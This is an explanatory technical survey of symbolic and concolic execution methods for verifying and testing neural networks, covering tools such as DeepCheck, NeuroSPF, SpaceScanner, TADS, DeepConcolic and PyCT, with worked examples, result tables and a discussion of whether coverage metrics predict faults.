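DeepCheck was tested on an MNIST network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of ten neurons, ten outputs and 92% accuracy. On an image of a 3, the pixels marked by coi traced the digit more closely than those marked by the other scores. Background pixels are black and have the value zero, so their coi score is zero whatever their coefficient, which makes this result less impressive than it looks. Pixel 742 had the highest co score for this image. It is in the second-last row, which handwriting in MNIST rarely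 reaches.

All three scores also depend only on the predicted class. The label changes when another class's output exceeds the predicted class's output, so it depends on the difference between the two. A pixel that raises both outputs equally can rank high and still be useless for changing the label. The best test of the rankings is therefore whether they speed up the search for label changes.

### Changing the label without changing the pattern

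For this search, DeepCheck makes one or two pixels symbolic and keeps all the others at their original values. Each hidden neuron then contributes a short inequality. With one symbolic pixel X, it has the form

B + C · X > 0 if the neuron was on, or B + C · X ≤ 0 if it was off,

where B now also contains the contribution of all the fixed pixels. DeepCheck adds the condition that a different class has the highest score, and limits X to valid pixel values. It then asks Z3, a widely used solver, for a value of X that satisfies everything. If Z3 finds one, the new image has the original activation pattern and a different label.

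We can do this by hand for the modified small network. At (0, −0.2) the scores are 0 and −0.1, so class 1 wins. Let x₂ be the unknown X. The pattern requires X < 0. Class 2 wins if 0.5X > −0.5X − 0.1, which means X > −0.1. Any X between −0.1 and 0 solves the problem, such as the −0.05 used above.

On the image of the 3, only one of the 784 pixels could change the label by itself. Turning it black made the network classify the image as an 8. A row-by-row search from the top left corner needed 346 attempts to reach this pixel. It ranked 21st by coi, 169th by co and 254th by abs.

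Testing all pairs of pixels would have taken 306,936 queries, so DeepCheck tried only the 741 pairs among the 39 pixels with the highest coi scores. Of these, 93 succeeded, including 38 that contain the pixel that works alone. Those 38 succeed automatically because the solver can leave the other pixel unchanged. In the remaining 55, neither pixel is enough by itself.

Gopinath and colleagues repeated the search on one training image per digit:

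| Digit | Pixels that work alone | Wrong labels from one pixel | Attempts in scan order | Attempts in coi order | Two-pixel attacks | Of these, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 244 | 1 | 548 | 60 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 489 | 6 | 198 | 87 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 516 | 19 | 48 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 346 | 21 | 93 | 55 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 71 | 1 | 260 | 114 |
| 5 | 36 | 3 | 103 | 1 | 463 | 100 |
| 6 | 1 | 5, 8 | 486 | 2 | 287 | 186 |
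| 7 | 47 | 9 | 156 | 1 | 651 | 75 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 211 | 19 | 111 | 36 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 240 | 13 | 171 | 96 |

(The two-pixel counts for 6 and 7 seem to include some pairs more than once. Only 38 pairs can contain the single pixel that works for the 6, but the table implies 101 such attacks. Some pairs can produce several wrong labels, which may explain it.)

Each of the ten images had at least one pixel that worked alone, and there were 126 such pixels in total. Trying pixels in order of coi found the first one after 8.4 attempts on average, compared with 286 in scan order. Ranking by coi is less reliable for finding all of them. The top 78 pixels included every such pixel for five of the images, but fewer than 60% of the 126 overall.

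An activation pattern alone therefore does not fix the label, even close to ordinary training images. The theory allowed for this but did not show that a decision condition would matter so often in practice. Gopinath and colleagues called the finding surprising and pointed out that earlier testing tools had missed such cases because they searched for inputs that switch on new neurons. For comparison, they attacked the same 3 with the fast gradient sign method, which altered almost every pixel on the digit and produced a very different activation pattern.

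The numbers come from ten images and one small network, and I don't expect them to carry over to larger networks. With 30 hidden neurons, a region can be wide enough for a pixel to change a lot without moving the input out of the region. Regions in networks with more neurons are usually narrower.

### What a failed search proves

If the solver finds no solution, the 2019 paper calls this a proof that the network is robust to changes in the chosen inputs. This holds only for changes that keep the activation pattern the same.

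In the original small network, without the −0.1, suppose x₁ stays at 1 and x₂ varies from −2. The activation pattern at (1, −2) requires x₂ ≤ −1, and the network chooses class 1 for every such value, so DeepCheck's search finds no label change. But at x₂ = 0.9, neuron B is on, C is off, D is on, and the network chooses class 2. Changing x₂ alone can therefore change the label, but only outside the region that DeepCheck searches.

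The 2019 paper also tested a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative from their last 30 words, with 76% accuracy. The network represents each word by 30 numbers, so DeepCheck added up the importance scores of each word's numbers and made the most important words symbolic. The numbers the solver returns may not correspond to any word. DeepCheck therefore chose the nearest real word and ran the network again to check that the label had changed.

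In one negative review, replacing "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode" made the network classify it as positive. Across the paper's eleven reviews, choosing words by importance required 6.7 replacements on average, compared with 14.4 for random choice, although random choice did better on four of them. Some of the successful changes were hardly small, such as one that replaced 17 of a review's 30 words. Converting the solver's numbers to real words can also change the activation pattern, so the guarantee for those numbers does not carry over to the final review.

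### NeuroSPF and the cost of a general tool

DeepCheck uses purpose-built code, whereas *NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) translates networks into Java so that an existing tool, Symbolic PathFinder, can analyse them. The translator accepts models from the machine learning library Keras, including convolutional and max pooling layers. The user can mark inputs as symbolic, as in DeepCheck, or mark weights and biases to look for changes that would repair a faulty network.

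In their demonstration, they made one pixel of an image of an 8 symbolic and had the tool search for a value that would produce any output other than 8. After 54 seconds, it found that raising the pixel from 0 to 218 (out of 255) changed the output to 9.

Symbolic PathFinder can explore both branches of an if-statement, so its search isn't limited to the original activation pattern. The search is manageable with one free pixel, because the possible images all lie on a line, and lines in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments crossed only about as many regions as the network had neurons. Each additional free pixel adds a dimension, and the number of paths grows rapidly.

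Much of the engineering in NeuroSPF concerns a more ordinary problem, reading the weights. Symbolic PathFinder runs Java in its own slow virtual machine, so Usman and colleagues moved file reading out of it. The times for 100 images were:

| Network | Keras | Translated Java | Plain Symbolic PathFinder | NeuroSPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 96% accuracy | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | over 1 hour | 34.1 s |
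| MNIST, 100% accuracy | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 40 min | 43.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 87% accuracy | 0.1 s | 4.2 s | over 1 hour | 32 min |

The CIFAR-10 network has 15 layers and 890,000 parameters, which is large for this field. But the table shows only the overhead of running a network in the tool. The computation a symbolic analysis needs depends on how many values are symbolic and how many paths they make possible, and Usman and colleagues write that making all inputs symbolic "will likely not scale".

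### Estimating how likely an outcome is

A search for a changed label gives a yes-or-no result, but an analyst may also want to know how often the network gives a certain answer. Random sampling can estimate this, but it easily misses rare failures. If one input in a million causes a failure, 10,000 random inputs have only a 1% chance of including one.

In *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020) analyzed activation regions instead of single inputs. Their tool, SpaceScanner, runs the network on a concrete input, collects the constraints for its activation pattern, and computes the region's probability under a chosen input distribution. It skips later inputs that produce a pattern it has already seen. The probabilities collected so far give lower and upper bounds on the answer, and these bounds tighten as the tool explores more regions.

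Suppose inputs to the original small network are spread evenly over a disc centred on the origin, and we want the probability that class 1 has the highest score, with no tie. Each region is a wedge, so its probability is its angle as a fraction of the full circle.

| Input | Pattern | Class | Probability of region | Bounds for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | new | 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% to 100% |
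| (0, 1) | new | 2 | 25.0% | 25.0% to 75.0% |
| (1, 0) | new | 1 | 18.9% | 43.9% to 75.0% |
| (3, −1) | seen before | | | unchanged |
| (−2, 1) | new | tie | 25.0% | 43.9% to 50.0% |

The true value is 43.9%, and the two regions still missing can only lower the upper bound. Unlike a statistical estimate, these bounds are certain for the assumed distribution. Each region of this network has a single class. If a region of another network has more than one, the decision condition divides it, and the analyst measures the two parts separately.

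Converse and colleagues used SpaceScanner to analyse fairness, robustness and sensitivity to inputs. *On the Probabilistic Analysis of Neural Networks* (Pasareanu, 2020) described a case study on ACAS Xu, whose five inputs suit the method much better than an image's 784 because measuring a region's volume takes a lot of computation in many dimensions. In image networks, almost every image also has its own region, so each run would probably add too little probability to bring the bounds close together quickly.

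### A decision tree with every path

SpaceScanner's answer is exact only once the paths it has explored account for all the probability. Some researchers have tried to list all the paths from the start, in effect running DeepCheck's calculation for both the active and inactive cases of every neuron.

A *Typed Affine Decision Structure*, or TADS, stores the result as a decision tree. Each inner node tests a linear inequality in the inputs, and each leaf holds an affine formula for the outputs. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) gives the rules for building one. The construction starts with the inputs and carries an affine function of them through the network.

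1. At a layer of weights and biases, apply the layer to the current function.
2. At a ReLU, add a node that tests whether the value entering it is at least zero. On the "yes" branch the function stays as it is, and on the "no" branch that neuron's component becomes zero.
3. At the end of the network, store the function in a leaf.

Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs, hidden layers of four and three neurons, and one output. Its seven ReLUs allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of active and inactive states. After they remove the paths that no input can follow, the tree has 13 leaves.

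Much of the saving comes from the first layer, where the neurons receive a + 2b, a − 2b and the negatives of these two values. The status of one neuron in each pair therefore settles that of the other, apart from inputs that give exactly zero. To evaluate the input (6, 1), we follow four tests:

- a + 2b ≥ 0 holds, since the value is 8.
- a − 2b ≥ 0 holds, since the value is 4.
- 2a − 2 ≥ 0 holds, since the value is 10.
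- a + 2b − 6 ≥ 0 holds, since the value is 2.

The leaf contains a + 6b − 16, which gives −4, the same as the network's output. The tree matches the network exactly on every input, unlike explanation methods that fit a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. To get class labels instead of scores, an analyst can add tests below each leaf that compare the scores.

A full tree can have up to 2ⁿ paths for a network with n neurons. Real networks usually have fewer, but Schlüter and Nolte still consider a full tree infeasible for most networks of interest, which they estimate have at least 100 neurons.

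However, the number of inputs matters as much as the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of 20 billion regions for 300 neurons and five inputs drops to about 45,000 if the network has only two inputs. A computer could easily store a tree with 45,000 leaves, but it would be impractical for a person to read.

### Enumerating feasible paths layer by layer

Such an enumeration can spend most of its work on infeasible paths, so it helps to reject them early. If no input satisfies a path's first-layer constraints, the whole path is infeasible. A 2022 method by Böing and colleagues therefore works layer by layer. It finds the feasible patterns of the first layer, extends each with every combination in the second layer, discards those that a solver finds infeasible, and repeats this for each remaining layer.

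In the network of Schlüter and Nolte, checking every complete combination takes 128 queries, while checking layer by layer takes 48. The first layer takes 16 queries and leaves four possible patterns (again ignoring values of exactly zero). Each pattern has eight continuations to check, so the second layer takes 32 queries and leaves the 13 paths. Checking layer by layer saves more queries in deeper networks, because one impossible pattern in an early layer can rule out many more complete paths.

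Böing and colleagues measured the effect on a server with 72 processors:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| 19 ReLUs, all complete paths first, checks afterwards | unfinished after 5 days |
| 19 ReLUs, layer by layer | 5 hours |
| 19 ReLUs, layer by layer in parallel | 50 minutes |
| 38 ReLUs, layer by layer in parallel | 15 hours |
| 38 ReLUs, checking one property on the paths found | 5 min 25 s |
| 38 ReLUs, same property on the whole network, solver MathSAT | 43 minutes |
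| 38 ReLUs, same property on the whole network, solver Z3 | 5.9 days |

For a single property, enumeration is far slower than giving the whole network to MathSAT. It could be faster over many properties, since the list of paths stays valid as long as the weights do not change. If every property took as long as this one, enumeration would match MathSAT's total time after 24 properties. However, this estimate rests on a small sample, and Böing and colleagues call their results preliminary.

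The paper's estimate that about 1% of patterns are feasible must be far too high for the larger network. One per cent of its 2³⁸ patterns would be 2.7 billion paths, and checking them in 5 minutes and 25 seconds would require more than eight million solver queries per second. The estimate fits the smaller network better, where it gives about 5,000 paths.

Even so, enumeration soon takes too long. A rate of 5,000 paths in 50 minutes is fewer than two per second. At that rate, enumerating the estimated 20 billion regions of an ACAS Xu network would take over 300 years, and each query would be harder because the network is larger. Faster code and more processors would help, but neither would make enumeration feasible for an image classifier.

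### Exploring part of the tree

Most practical tools therefore perform *partial* symbolic execution, meaning they skip some paths or stop before the end of a path. DeepCheck is an extreme case because it follows only one path per image through a network with about a billion conceivable patterns.

One way to shrink the tree is to restrict the inputs. Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, wanted to prove that a given MNIST digit keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most a small amount. The images within this limit form a small box. The team placed the inequalities for the box at the top of the tree and removed every path that leads outside it. This shrinks the tree considerably, but they found that it typically still grows exponentially when all 784 pixels can vary.

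They then reduced the number of inputs with *principal component analysis*, a standard technique that describes each image by a few numbers chosen to preserve as much of the dataset's variation as possible. Sixteen numbers are enough to reconstruct recognisable digits. Searching only the images that these numbers can produce makes the tree manageable and may reveal adversarial examples. If the search finds none, the original network may still have some, because the search leaves out most of the images in the box.

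To get a proof, Nolte and colleagues changed the network. In their modified networks, every image first passes through the reduction, so the rest of the network receives only the few remaining numbers. A proof for all values these numbers can take for images in the box therefore covers every image in the box. They argue that the change is harmless if the new network is still accurate, and report only a small loss of accuracy. This is reasonable for someone who can still choose a network, but it does not help with one already in use. They also acknowledge that dedicated verifiers scale better than their trees.

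*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) left the network unchanged and computed its exact linear pieces only on low-dimensional subsets of the input space. This suits questions that are only about such a subset. Integrated gradients, for example, measures the importance of pixels by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline image to the actual one. With the exact pieces along that line, one can calculate the average without guessing how many sample points are enough. The result applies only to images on the line.

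Another approach is to stop early on some paths, as in Schlüter and Nolte's *partial TADS*, which has leaves at different depths. A leaf placed after the first hidden layer holds an affine formula for that layer's outputs and a pointer to the network's next operation. The analyst can extend any leaf by carrying out this operation, which either updates the formula or splits the leaf in two. Other leaves stay as they are, so the analyst uses time and memory only on paths that matter for the question.

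Unfinished leaves leave gaps in a proof, but it is often possible to close them without exploring further. *Abstract interpretation* does this by calculating a range that certainly contains every possible value of a neuron. Take the original small network and all inputs with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 0. Adding and subtracting the extreme values gives these ranges:

| Neuron | Value entering the ReLU | Lowest | Highest |
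|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 3 |
| B | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.5A − 0.2B | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| D | −0.5A + 0.1B | −1.5 | −0.3 |

C is always on and D is always off, so class 1 wins throughout the box. Neuron B is off at the corner (1, −1) and on elsewhere, so the box touches two activation regions, but the proof did not need to separate them. The ranges may be wider than necessary because they ignore that A and B depend on the same inputs. If they are too wide to show which class wins, the analyst splits on one undecided neuron and calculates narrower ranges for the on and off cases.

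This alternation of splitting and bounding, known as *branch and bound*, also works for probabilities. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) refines lower and upper bounds on one or more probabilities until they are tight enough to prove or disprove a given condition. *BaB-prob* (2025) first bounds the probability that the output is positive, with no constraints. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits on a hidden neuron, requiring it to be on in one branch and off in the other, then bounds the probability in each branch and adds the results.

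Each branch in BaB-prob is thus a partial pattern. SpaceScanner needs the complete path of a concrete input before it can count any probability, whereas BaB-prob can settle a question before most neurons' activation states are fixed. However, BaB-prob has to use linear bounds on the output instead of an exact formula, and how far it must split depends on how tight those bounds are.

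## Experiments that use concolic execution to generate test inputs

DeepCheck stays inside the activation region of its starting image, whereas test generators use the path condition to leave that region. They take the path of a recorded run, switch one neuron on or off, and solve for an input that follows the changed path, much as DART does for ordinary programs. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presented the first such method for neural networks, in a tool called DeepConcolic. A network has far too many activation patterns to test each one, so the tool works through a shorter list of *coverage requirements*, such as "at least one test turns neuron B on". *Coverage* is the share of these requirements that the tests meet.

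### How DeepConcolic finds the next test

The tool starts with a single input as its test suite. If the goal is to turn on every hidden neuron at least once, it then repeats these steps:

1. Run the tests and cross off every neuron that is on in at least one of them.
2. Among the remaining neurons, choose the neuron and the test for which the value entering the neuron comes closest to turning it on. Typical values differ between layers, so the tool rescales them with one factor per layer.
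3. Take the activation pattern of that test and switch the chosen neuron. Keep all neurons in earlier layers as recorded and leave the rest free.
4. Use linear programming to find the input nearest to the test that satisfies this new pattern.
5. Check that the new input is valid, meaning that it lies within a set distance of an input with a known label, such as a training image.
6. Add a valid input to the suite. Otherwise try again, and give up on the requirement once the search exceeds a computing limit.

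For the linear program, let u be the value entering a neuron and v the value it passes on. Each neuron N has the constraint

u_N = b_N + the sum of w · v over all neurons that feed into N

and one of the following pairs:

- if N must be on, u_N ≥ 0 and v_N = u_N
- if N must be off, u_N < 0 and v_N = 0

Sun and colleagues count a value of exactly zero as on. The weights w and biases b are known, so all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. The program minimises a number d, subject to −d ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ d for every input number i, where x is the old test and x′ the new one. This makes d the largest change to any single input number, which is called the L∞ distance. Straight-line distance contains squares, so a linear program cannot minimise it.

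The problem is linear only because step 3 fixes the recorded statuses in the earlier layers. Those statuses and the target's form a closed pattern, so a single linear program can search every input that satisfies it. If the program finds no solution, no input with those earlier statuses can turn the target on. An input with different statuses might still turn it on, but the program cannot find that input.

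### Three tests for the small network

The network with neurons A to D illustrates both the method and this blind spot. Suppose the test suite contains only (1, −2), which turns on A and C. B receives −1 and D receives −1.5, so with equal scaling factors the tool chooses B. A linear program can't require a value to be strictly above zero, so let every neuron that must be on receive at least 0.2. B is in the first hidden layer, so there are no earlier neurons to hold fixed. The nearest solution is (1.6, −1.4).

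Only D is left to turn on. It receives −1.5 on the old test and −1.48 on the new one, so the tool starts from the new test, where A and B are both on. The nearest input that keeps them on and turns on D is (1.6, 1.4).

| Test | A | B | C | D | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | on | off | on | off | 1 |
| (1.6, −1.4) | on | on | on | off | 1 |
| (1.6, 1.4) | on | on | off | on | 2 |

If the tool had started from (1, −2) instead, the search for D would have failed, because with A on and B off, D receives −0.5A, which is always negative. The successful search found a solution that differs from (1.6, −1.4) by 2.8 in one coordinate, but (1, 1) also turns on D and differs by at most 2.4 in either coordinate. The tool missed this closer input because A is off there. On an image classifier, a restriction like this can make the tool return a more heavily altered image than necessary, which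 may then fail the validity check.

Trying other tests as starting points gives the tool more chances to succeed. However, according to Sun and colleagues, deciding whether any set of tests can meet a given requirement is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

### Neuron, sign-sign and boundary coverage

The goal in the example was *neuron coverage*, the share of hidden neurons that are on in at least one test. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced this measure, and Huang and colleagues compare it to statement coverage in ordinary software, which requires tests to run every statement at least once. The three tests above reach 100% neuron coverage but visit only three of the network's six activation regions and neither of the two with a tie.

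How hard it is to achieve full neuron coverage depends on the network and the definition. Sun, Huang and colleagues remark in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a few training inputs can reach 100%. Yet in the DeepXplore experiments, all 10,000 MNIST test images reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks. Part of the difference may come from the threshold that a neuron's output must exceed to count as covered. In the original definition, this threshold can be set above zero (*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, 2022).

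*Sign-sign coverage* is stricter. It adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion that NASA developed and that guidance for avionics software applies to the most critical programs. For the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", MC/DC requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own. If b is not 0 and c is not 4, the outcome is true when a > 3 and false otherwise, so one test with a > 3 and one without it show the effect of that condition.

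In the neural version, a neuron plays the part of the decision and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. A pair of neurons in adjacent hidden layers counts as covered if two tests exist such that

- the neuron in the earlier layer switches,
- every other neuron in that layer keeps its status, and
- the neuron in the later layer switches.

The small network has four such pairs. Between (1, −2) and (1.6, 1.4), B switches, A stays on, and C and D both switch, which covers the pairs B–C and B–D. A is on in all three tests, so the pairs A–C and A–D remain uncovered and sign-sign coverage is 50%. Adding the tests (−0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1) raises coverage to 100%. Together, the five tests reach five of the six regions.

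However, the analogy with MC/DC is imperfect because neurons pass on numbers rather than true-or-false values. C and D also switch between (1.6, −1.4) and (1.6, 1.4), even though A and B stay on and only their values change. So when B and C both switch, B's switch may not have caused C's. Sun and colleagues recognised this in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced the measure, and proposed three further criteria. One of them, value-sign coverage, covers the case in which a neuron switches although no neuron in the previous layer does.

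*Neuron boundary coverage* is based on extreme neuron values rather than on/off patterns. Each neuron has a lower and an upper bound, usually the smallest and largest values it produced on the training data. For each neuron, the tests should include one that takes its value below the lower bound and one that takes it above the upper bound. DeepConcolic searches for these tests by keeping the whole activation pattern of an existing test and adding a constraint such as u_N > h_N, where h_N is the upper bound. Each search therefore stays inside one region, as in DeepCheck.

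Even tests that achieve full coverage sample few of the regions in a network of practical size. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so full neuron coverage needs at most 300 tests, provided every neuron can be turned on. It has 12,500 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers, so sign-sign coverage needs at most 25,000 tests. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for such a network was about 20 billion regions.

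### What DeepConcolic found on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues tested DeepConcolic on one network trained on MNIST and another trained on CIFAR-10, but didn't report the networks' sizes. They allowed up to 12 hours per run and averaged the coverage over at least ten runs. They used two distance measures, L∞ and L0. L0 counts the altered pixels and doesn't suit linear programming, so the tool minimises it with a separate optimisation method.

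For comparison they ran DeepXplore, which takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs that make them disagree while turning on new neurons. It has three modes, which change the lighting of an image, cover part of it or black out small patches. Both tools started from a random image and aimed for neuron coverage:

| Dataset | DeepConcolic, L∞ | DeepConcolic, L0 | DeepXplore, three modes |
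|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.60% | 95.91% | 80.77% to 82.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.98% | 98.63% | 77.56% to 83.25% |

DeepConcolic reached higher coverage than DeepXplore in every case, although on CIFAR-10 with L∞ it beat DeepXplore's best mode by less than two percentage points. It also took far longer than DeepXplore, which finished within seconds. The comparison doesn't show what coverage DeepXplore would have reached with many more starting images in the same time. DeepConcolic needs only one network, which is a practical advantage.

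Once the suite is complete, a separate check counts adversarial examples. It compares the network's label for each test with the known label of the nearest original image, and Sun and colleagues counted a mismatch if the two images differed by at most 0.3 in L∞ or 100 pixels in L0. The percentages below are apparently shares of all generated tests, and the distances belong to the closest adversarial example found:

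| Goal and distance | MNIST, share | MNIST, closest | CIFAR-10, share | CIFAR-10, closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, L∞ | 13.93% | 0.0039 | 0.79% | 0.0039 |
| Sign-sign coverage, L∞ | 0.02% | 0.1215 | 0.36% | 0.0039 |
| Boundary coverage, L∞ | 0.20% | 0.0806 | 7.71% | 0.0113 |
| Neuron coverage, L0 | 0.53% | 1 pixel | 5.59% | 1 pixel |
| Boundary coverage, L0 | 0.09% | 1 pixel | 4.13% | 1 pixel |

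A distance of 0.0039 (1/255) is a single grey level, the smallest possible change. Examples at this distance are convincing faults because nobody would expect such a change to alter the label. Examples near the limits are more doubtful because a hundred pixels are about an eighth of an MNIST image, and changing that many can turn some digits into something a person would also read differently. The automatic check cannot detect when this happens.

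The rows are hard to compare because, for sign-sign and boundary coverage, the team started from 1,000 images instead of one and tested only some of the neurons. They left out sign-sign coverage with L0 because the optimisation took too long, and they describe the tool's boundary coverage as limited.

Sun and colleagues also used the tool to look for pairs of nearby inputs with very different outputs. For one MNIST image, they measured the ratio of the output change to the input change. The highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, while the tool found pairs with ratios up to 10.38. It used a step-by-step numerical search that does not encode activation patterns, so the result is evidence for guided search in general, not for solving path conditions.

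### Searching for a new label directly

DeepConcolic uses its solver to find an input with a new activation pattern, then checks the label. PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, searches for inputs that change the label instead. *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) extended PyCT to neural networks, including convolutional and recurrent ones, by rewriting their layers as plain Python loops.

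The tool makes a few pixels symbolic and keeps a queue of conditions, one for each branch the run did not take. It solves one condition, runs the network on the solution, and stops if the label has changed. Otherwise, it adds conditions from the new run to the queue. Yu and colleagues choose the pixels at random or with SHAP, a method based on game theory that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

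Their version also accepts smooth activation functions, for which they add branches by hand. The code for tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, has separate branches for an input of zero, inputs of at least 3, inputs of at most −3, and everything else. All four branches compute the same formula. They only give the solver targets, and a programmer could have put them elsewhere. Unlike in a ReLU network, two inputs that follow the same path through this code need not share a linear formula.

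In Yu and colleagues' example, the symbolic input x starts at −0.8, and the value entering a tanh is 1.028 + 0.1x. The first stored condition sets this value to zero, which gives x = −10.28. This input doesn't change the class, so PyCT continues from there.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, added a way to choose the next branch. They use SHAP to estimate each neuron's influence on the output, and PyCT then solves the conditions tied to the most influential neurons first. They compared this order with the original order of arrival, and with DeepConcolic, on an MNIST network with only 678 parameters:

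| Method | Images with a new label |
|---|---|
| PyCT, up to 8 pixels, by influence | 39 of 99 |
| PyCT, up to 8 pixels, in order of arrival | 15 of 99 |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | 94 of 100 |
| DeepConcolic, L∞ | 1 of 100 |

DeepConcolic's 94 successes came from heavily altered images, while its L∞ tests looked almost unchanged and nearly always kept their label. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because DeepConcolic aims to switch a required neuron. A small change may be enough to do that, and the solver then need not change the image further. The tools had different pixel allowances, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them. The comparison between the two orders is fairer, and the influence order more than doubled the number of successes.

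### What "symbolic" covers in a Transformer

The same paper applies PyCT to small Transformer classifiers, which contain attention layers. Hong and colleagues show with a worked example that only part of an attention layer stays symbolic. The example's input has two positions, a symbolic number v followed by the constant 1. In the recorded run, v is 2.

The layer first scores how strongly each position should attend to itself and to the other position. For the first position, the scores are 3(v + 1)²/√2 for itself and 6(v + 1)/√2 for the second. Both formulas are exact, but the first is quadratic because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on v. The code then finds the largest score and subtracts it from the scores to avoid very large exponentials. Finding the largest score requires comparisons, which create the branches. Together, the comparisons for the two positions require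 v > 1. Softmax would give the same result without the subtraction, so these branches, like those for tanh, come from how the programmer wrote the code.

PyCT cannot pass the exponentials in the next step to its solver, so it replaces them with their values from the recorded run. This fixes the attention weights for the first position at 0.998 and 0.002. The first number the layer computes for this position then has the formula 0.998v + 1.002.

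That formula is correct at v = 2 but only approximate elsewhere. At v = 1.2, which follows the same path, it gives 2.20, but the layer computes 2.14 because the weights have shifted. A solver that uses such formulas can miss real label changes and propose inputs that don't behave as predicted. Hong and colleagues run the original network on every solution, so each reported change is real. But a failed search doesn't prove that no label change exists, even among inputs that follow the recorded path. *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, another version of the paper, adds that fixing the exponentials could bias which constraints the tool explores.

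They tested two models on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with up to an hour per image. The models have one and two attention layers, with 8,747 and 103,795 parameters. The last two columns are averages over the successful searches:

| Model and allowance | Order of branches | Images with a new label | Constraints solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 1 pixel | by influence | 67 of 100 | 164 | 1,031 s |
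| One layer, 1 pixel | order of arrival | 65 of 100 | 321 | 1,272 s |
| One layer, 2 pixels | by influence | 6 of 31 | 90 | 1,532 s |
| One layer, 2 pixels | order of arrival | 1 of 33 | 1 | 536 s |
| Two layers, 1 pixel | by influence, earlier layers first | 8 of 29 | 19 | 472 s |
| Two layers, 1 pixel | by influence, 30 s limit per constraint | 7 of 29 | 13 | 628 s |
| Two layers, 1 pixel | order of arrival | 11 of 29 | 303 | 561 s |

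Changing two pixels succeeded less often than changing one, even though every one-pixel change is also a permitted two-pixel change. One of the two-pixel rows covers 33 images, the same number on which the one-pixel search by influence had failed, so the team may have used only the difficult images, though the paper doesn't state this. Longer formulas probably also slow the search.

On the one-layer model, ranking constraints by influence halved the solver's work but found only two more one-pixel changes. On the two-layer model, it found fewer changes than solving the constraints in order of arrival. Some constraints in the later layers exceeded one gigabyte, and solving many small constraints was apparently more productive than solving a few influential ones.

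These results show that concolic testing can find real faults in an attention network, but the method is already hard to apply to a model with about 100,000 parameters. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based attacks are computationally efficient, but they do not run one on the same images. Spending an hour per image is therefore hard to justify from these results if the only goal is to find adversarial examples.

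### Whether coverage predicts faults

Coverage-guided testing assumes that tests that exercise more of a network's behaviour are more likely to reveal errors. In their survey of 89 papers, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) identify this assumption but list the correlation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. They also call for standardised evaluation, because studies use different datasets, networks and measures of success.

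*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) was an early challenge to the assumption. Hong and colleagues object that coverage metrics treat all neurons alike, regardless of their importance to the decision, and so can miss critical weaknesses. In support, they cite two earlier critiques, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* by Li and colleagues (2019) and *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020).

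DeepConcolic's results partly support the critics. On MNIST, it reached similar neuron coverage with both distances, 97.60% and 95.91%, but the share of adversarial examples was 13.93% with L∞ and 0.53% with L0. A developer could infer almost nothing from the coverage of these two suites about how many faults they contain. Sun and colleagues noted the large difference and recommended examining coverage criteria with several distance metrics.

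Using the stricter criterion did not reveal more faults either. Only 0.02% of the tests for sign-sign coverage on MNIST were adversarial, but this is weak evidence because the starting images differed and only some neurons were selected. A better experiment would compare test suites of equal size that differ only in coverage. Larger suites usually have higher coverage and reveal more faults because they contain more tests, so coverage and the number of faults can rise together even if coverage does not help find faults.

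One defence of neuron coverage is that the DeepXplore experiments found it much more informative than code coverage, the share of program lines that the tests run. But code coverage is a weak baseline, because a network runs almost the same lines of code for every input. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* attributes the problem to criteria that are too weak and proposes stricter ones that an algorithm can still satisfy in reasonable time. The paper concedes that the link between coverage and correct behaviour is debatable even for ordinary software, but argues that high coverage can increase users' confidence.

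A more modest defence treats coverage as a diagnostic tool. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a program that measures six coverage metrics and helps developers inspect a network's internals during testing. This use does not require coverage to correlate with faults. A developer may want to know that a neuron is off in every test, for example, because the tests then provide no information about what the network does when that neuron is on.

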